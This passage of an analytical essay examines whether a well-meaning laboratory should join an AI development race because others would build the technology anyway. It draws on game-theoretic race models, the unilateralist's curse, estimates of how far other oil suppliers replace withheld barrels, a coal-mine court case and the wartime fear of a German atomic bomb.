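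The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks, may fit that description, because each side wants to win. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between an ordinary pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *w*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the extra risk of catastrophe.

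Accelerating while the rival does not therefore gains a country (0.5 − *w*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. When the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is larger, it has two equilibria, with both countries going slowly or both accelerating. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *w* be 25 per cent, so that the gain is 20. One country's expected results are then as follows:

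| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the other accelerates | 30 | 10 |

Despite its title, the RAND report has a model in which the race becomes a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, once the shared harm is large enough. In both games, though, a country should accelerate if its rival does, because one country speeding up is enough to cause the full harm, and the other can't reduce it by staying slow.

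In a longer version of the model, AGI may arrive in any one of many rounds, and the countries earn returns from lesser AI systems until then. These returns matter more when AGI is less likely to arrive in a given round. With a cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, joint restraint is stable if a country would earn at least 1.1 more per round by going slowly than by accelerating alone. That condition is hard for a commercial technology to meet. Abraham and colleagues also find that the threat of permanent acceleration in response to another country's acceleration can support restraint in some conditions.

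*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on LessWrong in August 2026, answers people who defend racing on the grounds that the other side would otherwise win. It quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who holds that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post models two sides that each either build a superintelligent system or don't, and assumes the following:

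- If neither builds, nothing happens, and both get 0.
- If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.
- The first system prevents or defeats any later one, so only the winner's system can cause doom.
- If the winner keeps control of its system, it gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount.
- If the winner loses control, both sides lose *D*.

With a chance of doom *d*, a side that builds alone can expect (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. This is less than the 0 it would get from joint restraint if *d* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover comes at 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. Ash's 50 per cent is the crossover only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, one side's expected results are:

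| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The 5 per cent column is a prisoner's dilemma and the 20 per cent column is a stag hunt. So either game can arise in both models, and in both a larger shared danger turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Two assumptions explain most of the difference between the models.

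The more important difference between the models is what happens when both sides show restraint. In the RAND model, somebody still builds AGI, and each country still has a 50 per cent chance of coming second, so a worse fate for the loser makes acceleration more tempting. In the LessWrong model, joint restraint means that nobody builds AGI and nobody loses, so the harm from losing has no effect on the crossover. The LessWrong result applies to an agreement to stop, and someone who expects AGI to be built even if both sides show restraint should use the RAND model.

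The models also differ in how they describe the danger. Abraham and colleagues treat the harm as a single number, which they don't estimate. The LessWrong post multiplies the chance of doom by how bad doom would be, and uses public statements by the heads of AI companies to argue that the chance is high enough. One commenter objected that winning might be more good than doom would be bad, because the winner could use all future resources for its own values. If winning were ten times as good as doom would be bad, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma up to a 91 per cent chance of doom.

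Even if the post is right that the game is a stag hunt, restraint may be hard to reach. In the 20 per cent column, a side should hold back only if it is at least 44 per cent confident that the other will. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 71 per cent. Fear of a rival's victory cannot turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the bad equilibrium, in which neither side holds back, much more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner partly had this in mind when he argued, in a 2024 passage that the post quotes, that arms control would be unstable because either side could break away so easily.

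Other writers have also questioned the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make superintelligence look decisive also make racing for it extremely dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) denies that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, still begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which both choose sabotage.

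The answer also depends on how good the peaceful outcome is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which winning is worth at most 1.5 and the chance of doom is at least 10 per cent. A country would then gain from breaking an agreement only if it had at least about a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. The figure follows if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and doom are worth 0, since 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.74 is about 1. These values treat doom as no worse than losing, so the agreement holds because sharing the benefits is nearly as good as winning them.

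*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four kinds of race, depending on how each country weighs its fear of catastrophe against its fear of the rival. In one, the leading country pauses because it fears catastrophe, even though it would probably win. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two profit-seeking firms always race when the risk is low. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or let their technology advance only as fast as safety does, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when the firms are more patient. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier still if firms also counted society's losses.

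That holds for firms that agree about what would be good for society. But suppose two altruistic laboratories each believe the world would do well if they won and badly if the other did. Because they rank the outcomes differently, they can face the same payoffs as two selfish rivals, and so can be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When they disagree about the harm

Well-meaning developers may also disagree about whether the technology is harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member wants only the common good and acts on their own estimate of whether the step would be worthwhile. Even if the step would be harmful, it will happen if the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile.

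If each of *n* developers mistakes a harmful technology for a good one with probability *e*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. For five developers who each err 10 per cent of the time, that chance is 41 per cent. For fifty, it is 99.5 per cent. This happens even if no developer is biased towards optimism, because random errors in both directions are enough. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much for an item that everyone else valued less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

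Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin expected little harm and some good hunting, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

A well-meaning developer who proceeds does so because they believe the technology is good, not because someone else will develop it anyway. But such developers' errors can persuade the others to proceed for that second reason. Suppose fifty developers each have a 14 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the technology safe. A developer who correctly sees the danger should expect at least one of the other 49 to make this mistake, and 14 per cent is just above the tipping belief for a group of fifty. So the developers who judged correctly proceed as well. In a group of five, this would take an error rate above 82 per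 cent.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is for developers to pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this takes time, and they may not know who else could act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, so sharing it would cause the harm they are trying to avoid. People also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

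Developers can instead correct for the curse on their own. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else proceeds, so each developer should ask what it would believe if all the others had judged the technology harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when true values and errors both vary by about one unit around zero. If only one person can act, that person should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should require at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could reason this way in practice.

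*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, is more hopeful. It shows that rational altruists would not simply act on their own judgement. Suppose that good and harmful technologies are equally common and that each of five developers judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If one of them favours the technology and learns that the other four oppose it, the chance that it is good is only about 0.14 per cent. Yet if everybody stayed silent for this reason, their silence would reveal nothing about what they thought. In the solution that the post works out, each developer who favours the technology proceeds only some of the time. For these five, its formula gives a probability of about one half. The results can be compared with those of a majority vote:

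| How the five decide | A harmful technology goes ahead | A good one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each allows for being the only one in favour | 23% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Reasoning alone roughly halves the danger, but it also loses some good technologies. A vote does far better, because it uses everyone's judgement rather than only the most favourable. This comparison treats releasing a harmful technology and missing a good one as equally bad. If the first were a thousand times worse, a developer whose judgement is 90 per cent reliable should not proceed on that judgement alone, even if no one else could build the technology. The vote also does well only because the five developers make independent errors. If they all learned the same mistaken lesson from the same experiments, they would all vote for the harmful technology.

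The remaining way is for developers to defer to the group even when they still disagree with it. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though developers are unlikely to adopt that rule. With voting, it is hard to decide who should take part. A vote among those able to build the technology excludes people who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means, as well as the millions it may affect. If one developer intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others may reasonably ask why it should have a vote.

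Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member would decide for the group and good projects would fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the rest support.

Deference can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the United States was doing in Vietnam, and most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Had he imagined a vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote open to outsiders might have favored the leak, and that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who failed. They accept that more conformity does harm where other pressures already discourage people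 from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, defends people who act alone more generally, and notes that those who invoke the curse often do so because they want to stop somebody else.

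## How joining a race changes what the others do

A developer that joins the race gives its competitors a new rival, and they may respond by hurrying, skipping tests or giving up. The five-premise argument leaves out these responses because it treats the competitors' behaviour as fixed.

Suppose that a lone laboratory would take its time and run a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If a second laboratory enters, the total risk rises to 15 per cent. The newcomer has added 5 percentage points, even though two thirds of the risk was there before it arrived and the disaster might have happened anyway. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, entering adds an expected harm of 50 units in return for a benefit of 1.

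A newcomer can make a race more dangerous without building anything dangerous itself. If the first laboratory cuts its testing to stay ahead, and the risk from its system rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the newcomer has added 5 percentage points of risk even if its own system is perfectly safe or never reaches the market.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of such a race that later researchers have extended. It works as follows:

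1. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the technology first.
4. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no effect.
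5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* stands for *enmity*, which is 0 if the team does not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

In this model, all the danger comes from competition. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win,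 so it loses less by lowering its safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 4 | Five teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
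| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions. When *μ* is 4, cutting corners rarely changes who wins, and the risk is much lower.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and with five teams a weak one rarely wins. More enmity between teams never reduces the danger. In a race between two teams with *μ* at 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 0 to 50 per cent when neither team knows any capabilities, and from 42 to 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities.

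A race is safest when the teams know nothing about their positions, because they can't tell when cutting corners would be worthwhile. Seeing a rival close behind gives a team that information.

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level 0.4 lower than the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.8, the runner-up can win with a safety level of about 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.4. Accepting defeat gives it the same expected payoff, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So 0.8 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

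If a newcomer joins 0.1 behind the leader, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The newcomer causes this increase even though it doesn't win and its own precautions have no direct effect on the risk. If it later drops out, the leader can slow down again and the risk returns to 20 per cent. If it had joined behind the existing runner-up, the risk would not have changed.

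The model gives every team the same enmity, but the calculation also works if they differ, and then the runner-up's enmity is the one that matters. If a newcomer is 0.1 behind the leader and has an enmity of only 0.1, it would rather let the leader win safely than overtake it. If the leader knows this, it can keep its safety at 0.8. An altruistic developer may therefore do little harm by joining a race if its rivals believe that it is altruistic, but a lot if they don't.

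Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to the model's assumptions that a team with even a slightly higher score is certain to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Both assumptions are extreme, and changing them alters some of the results, especially those about information.

### What each extra competitor adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the entry effect for AI companies. It models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. Safety gets 5 per cent, so at most 95 per cent can go to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of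 them stand to gain, and reaching the more advanced AI earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

| Number of labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row shows the pace that Gan calculates for several labs under a common rule, which is also the pace a lone lab would choose. In the model, the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase comes entirely from labs choosing to go faster. They do so partly because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and that share shrinks as labs join. Each new lab is also one more competitor from which the others can take the prize.

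By these figures, the third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk, which is an expected harm of 220 if everyone's combined loss would be 1,000. The fifth lab adds nothing, because four labs already race as fast as they can. This is the best support for the fifth lab's argument in any of these models, but the model assumes that a new lab brings no danger of its own. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard, the total risk rises with every lab up to the fifth, even though labs may slow down a little as others join.

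The percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent risk for three labs comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. If the risk with three racing labs is instead 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. Competition still accounts for most of the danger, but the gap is about 21 percentage points rather than 69.

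In the model in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the number of competitors has nearly the opposite effect. Each player decides how tightly to restrain its technology. A disaster hits everyone if the loosest restraints cross a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and looser restraints improve a player's chance of winning it. Being stricter than everyone else lowers a player's chance of winning and protects nobody, so all the players end up equally reckless, at a level set by whoever values winning most.

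Competitors can be very reckless even when they have much less to gain from winning than to lose from a disaster. In Polborn's numerical example, two players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a disaster, and the risk depends on how decisive a technical advantage is. If a 10 per cent stronger technology gives its owner a 57 per cent chance of winning, the risk of disaster is 6.7 per cent. If the same advantage gives a 95 per cent chance, the risk is 42 per cent. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, and there is another in which the players drop every restraint. A lone developer would keep to a level that it knew to be safe.

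All of the danger therefore comes from adding the second player. Adding a third with the same values reduces it slightly, from 6.7 to 6.1 per cent in the less decisive contest. Being a little more reckless is less likely to win the prize when a player has two rivals instead of one, but a disaster is just as bad for the player who causes it. In Gan's model, a lab's share of the danger shrinks as others join, but in Polborn's, a player who goes further than the rest raises everybody's risk by the full amount, however many others there are.

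The reassuring result holds only if the third player is almost as cautious as the first two. If it values winning at more than about a ninth of the loss from a disaster, rather than a tenth, the risk goes up. If it values winning at half the loss, the risk rises from 6.7 to 22 per cent, because the other two loosen their restraints in response.

In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has become worse than nothing for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is very close to the fifth laboratory's reasoning. It explains why a firm stays in the race once the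 others are racing, but in this model each additional firm shifts resources from safety to speed, so taking part does add harm.

### Leaders, laggards and dropping out

Where a newcomer stands in the race can matter as much as whether it joins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn to build a new technology. In each period, each state either deploys the technology or waits to learn more about it. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands well enough to make safer. A state with the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. How bad it is to lose depends on the enmity between the states, but a disaster is always worse than losing.

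A trailing state holds off deploying when enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning. If it then catches up, the danger grows, because it now has something to gain by deploying. But if the two states are bitter rivals and the trailing state has a reasonable chance with the technology it already has, it deploys despite the risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the trailing state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also take more risk when its rival is desperate, hoping to finish before the rival causes a disaster.

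A developer can add danger by joining a race as a capable competitor desperate to catch up, or by putting the current leader in that position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and that participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game cannot reproduce the stakes of a real disaster, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

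Stafford and colleagues describe the safest equilibrium for each set of conditions, so real rivals could act less safely. They also assume that the rate of progress is fixed and that a laggard can still win however far behind it is. If the race instead ended when the laggard gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point.

Their model also suggests that a newcomer with better safety research doesn't always lower the danger. In one example with low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version of the technology when it has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time they use it, unless one of them has mastered it. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Gan finds a milder version of this effect, in which labs race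 faster when safety research becomes more productive and so lose between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement.

A team that quits the race can reduce the risk from the others by more than the risk its own product would have posed. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. If the third lab stays in the race but almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

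When one lab holds back, its rivals do not always slow down too. Its restraint improves their chances of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and so a reason to slow down. But it also brings their chances closer to even, where a further head start helps most, and this gives them a reason to speed up. With three labs, Gan finds that if one slows down slightly, the others slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up when it is worth less.

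Joining can also lower the total risk. In the public version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is 80 per cent if the two strongest teams are 0.1 apart in capability and enmity is 0.5. If a newcomer then arrives 0.5 ahead of both, neither has any reason to challenge it, so it can take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. This only works if the newcomer uses its lead to slow down and the others stop competing, and the bitter, capable laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe would not accept defeat.

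A cautious newcomer may help even if it isn't leading the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris explains that a government project putting safety before speed could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. In this model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly has a similar effect on its rivals, because a slower competitor is less of a threat.

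An early entrant can also lead others to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiment at no cost. But if moving first brings large advantages, they deploy too early instead, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

### What rivals know about one another

Whether developers should be open about their progress depends on how decisive a small lead is. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the basic choice between safety and performance but allows the weaker of two states to win by luck. In its model, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is low, at 5, and an 88 per cent chance when it is 20.

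When states' capabilities are public, those that discover a wide gap compete less, but those that discover they are nearly level take fewer precautions. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (how much a small lead settles the race) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information applies mainly to highly decisive races. Greater decisiveness usually raises the risk whatever the states know.

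The 2023 paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. After the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race in space, Washington gave its own satellite programme higher priority. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations are possible. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, may not have been able to compete even if they had known.

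Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Suppose that neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and both would choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's precautions counted. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, both states choose 0.44 instead, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent. A laboratory that expects to lose therefore cannot assume that its own work will be harmless.

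Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two states and assume that both compete, so their model cannot directly show what happens when one stays out. They leave the decision to enter for later work.

Openness has another advantage when developers can react to one another over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-seeking firms can avoid a permanent race if, for example, the leader advances to a chosen point and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The paper finds that this is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems until deployment, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Seeing a rival close behind may tempt a developer to cut corners in a single decisive contest, but when developers can react to one another, seeing that a rival has paused makes it easier to pause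 as well.

### Which way the effect goes

Since joining can raise the risk or lower it, the fifth laboratory has to look at the particular race. Some of the relevant facts are observable:

| What to look at | Joining probably adds risk if | Joining may add little, or lower the risk, if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | The newcomer would be close behind the leader, or would leave a capable rival desperate to catch up | It would be well behind the existing runner-up, or so far ahead that the others give up |
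| Enmity | The competitors would see one another's success as nearly as bad as a disaster | They don't much mind who wins, and they know this about one another |
| Visibility | Rivals can see that the race is close and that a small lead will decide it | Rivals can see a wide gap, or can check that the newcomer is going slowly |

Enmity is the most reliable of these signs, because more of it never makes the race safer in the models of Armstrong, Stafford or Emery-Xu and their colleagues. A large gap is harder to interpret, because a trailing developer that has given up and one that is about to gamble may look much the same from outside. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so their reaction would count against going fast. A laboratory that treats its rivals' present speed as evidence of what they would do anyway could be mistaken, because they may be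 responding to its own plans.

If the fifth laboratory is a full altruist, it should stay out if joining raises the total risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the opening example, the second laboratory raises the risk by fifty times that amount. A latecomer to a crowded race may affect its rivals much less, but it would need to show that the effect is close to zero, and none of these models is precise enough to show this.

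## Whether others will in fact do it

The fifth laboratory's first premise is a forecast that others will develop the technology anyway. A fully altruistic laboratory needs either more than 99.9 per cent confidence in that forecast or a substitution rate above 99.9 per cent. Few people who use the argument estimate either figure. Economists have estimated how much of one seller's missing output other sellers replace. Historians know how some confident forecasts about rivals turned out, and experimenters have studied how people behave when they know someone else could take their place.

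### How much of a missing barrel other sellers replace

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and one producer withholds 1 million of them. Buyers now want more oil than sellers offer at the old price, so the price rises until buyers cut back and other producers pump more by enough to close the gap. How much of the gap each side closes depends on its *elasticity*, the percentage by which its quantity changes when the price rises by 1 per cent. If buyers use 0.3 per cent less and other producers supply 0.3 per cent more, each side closes half of the gap, and the substitution rate is 50 per cent.

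In general, if *e* is the elasticity of other producers and *d* is that of buyers, the substitution rate is *e*/(*e* + *d*). With *d* at 0.3, it varies as follows:

| Elasticity of other producers | Share of the missing oil that they replace |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 2.7 | 90% |
| 299.7 | 99.9% |

In the last row, a 1 per cent price rise would lead other producers to quadruple their output. Full replacement would require buyers who ignore the price completely, or rivals who can supply any amount without charging more.

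The Stockholm Environment Institute used the same ratio to check the work of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the US agency for offshore drilling. The agency had left out the extra oil people use when new supply lowers the price, although its own reports contained the elasticities needed to calculate it.

Estimates of how much withheld oil others would replace are far below 99.9 per cent. DeSmog's *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels* (2018) reports the institute's finding that each American barrel left undeveloped lowers world consumption by about half a barrel. Prest, Fell and colleagues estimate in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (2023) that withholding a barrel saves 40 to 50 per cent of the emissions from producing and burning it, so others replace 50 to 60 per cent. They also repeated the calculation 1.53 million times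 with different assumptions, and total emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of the runs. Withholding oil therefore very likely reduces total emissions, as long as the true elasticities lie within the range they tried.

A substitution rate of 50 or 60 per cent can still change an oil producer's decision, because the harm from a barrel is far less than a thousand times its profit. If a barrel did $80 of damage and earned $30, an altruistic producer would break even at a substitution rate of 62.5 per cent. At 60 per cent, the barrel would add $32 of harm, slightly more than its profit, so the producer should leave it in the ground. With the same damage and substitution rate, a field earning more than $32 a barrel would be worth developing.

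These estimates depend on assumed elasticities. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) examines how oil companies actually responded to 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Higher taxes mainly reduced exploration and discoveries, though they also quickly reduced the output of unconventional oil. Most of the effect of restraint therefore comes years later, because companies find fewer fields. Ahlvik and colleagues calculate that an extra royalty of 20 percentage points on producers everywhere would cut average annual emissions from oil by 5 to 7 per cent between 2020 and 2100. This is evidence about joint restraint, and one country acting alone would achieve less.

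Over a long enough period, others may burn nearly all the fuel that one country saves. *Carbon Leakage*, a study of what eventually happens to such fuel, points out that fossil fuels are finite. If people will sooner or later burn all the fuel worth extracting, that includes whatever one country saves today, and the share of its savings that others cancel out approaches 100 per cent. The share is lower if a global agreement or a cheap clean technology arrives early enough to keep some carbon underground for good. So a producer who says that restraint is futile is also predicting that climate policy will fail or succeed only late, and even then restraint delays the emissions.

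Buyers use the same argument as sellers, and they cannot both be right. If one buyer gives up a barrel of oil, the price falls and other buyers take up *d*/(*e* + *d*) of it, where *e* and *d* measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. This share and the share of a withheld barrel that other sellers would replace add up to 100 per cent. If other sellers would replace 90 per cent of what an oil company withholds, other buyers would take up only 10 per cent of what a customer gives up.

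### The coal mine that another would replace

In 2019 a court in New South Wales had to assess a version of this claim. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig the Rocky Hill mine for coking coal, which steelmakers use. Its expert argued that refusing permission would not reduce emissions, because other mines would supply the coal, and that emissions might rise if mining moved to countries with weaker rules.

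The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) found no proof that other mines would supply the coal if the Rocky Hill mine were refused. The company had given no evidence about demand, supply or the difference in price, which would determine whether another mine could take Rocky Hill's place. Coal-importing countries were tightening their own policies, and India had begun to tax coal. India or Indonesia might also follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. The court cited a 2017 American case about coal leases approved by the Bureau of Land Management. The agency had assumed that other coal would replace every ton it withheld. The appeal judges held that nothing in the agency's records supported this "perfect substitution assumption", and that it contradicted basic economics.

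Part of the Australian judgment supports the company's case more than the court admitted. Two experts on coal demand agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could supply all the coking coal that steelmakers were likely to need. The court used this to show that production would not move abroad and that the world did not need Rocky Hill. But if those mines had coal to spare, they could also have replaced much of Rocky Hill's output. The company had not proved a substitution rate of 100 per cent, but the true rate could still have been high.

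The court added that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because someone else might cause it. This objection to the fifth laboratory's fourth premise would apply even if replacement were certain. The court did not need either point to decide the case, because it held that the mine's planning, visual and social effects were enough to refuse it.

Environmental Law Australia, a legal website, calls the company's argument the "drug dealers defence". Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that earlier Australian judgments had accepted it. In September 2024, however, the High Court in London quashed permission for a coking coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. The developer had said the mine's coal would displace American coal, but Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the government had made a legal error in assuming that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions.

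Judges in these cases decide who must supply the evidence, but they do not measure the substitution rate. What they demand is still useful for the fifth laboratory. Besides showing that competitors exist, the laboratory has to show that they could expand, would want to, and would do so only if it held back.

### The German bomb

Anyone forecasting an invention has to guess what other people know and want, because there is no market price from which to estimate how much research a laboratory's rivals will do if it stops. The best-known guess of this kind, that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb, led the United States to build one.

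Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard prepared a letter, signed by Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Germany had excellent physicists and began a uranium project that year, so it was reasonable to fear that it might build a bomb.

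The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942. In the same year, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German physicists continued with small experiments, mainly aimed at building a reactor, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. American scientists achieved one in Chicago in December 1942. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied unit that followed the front line to investigate German science, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

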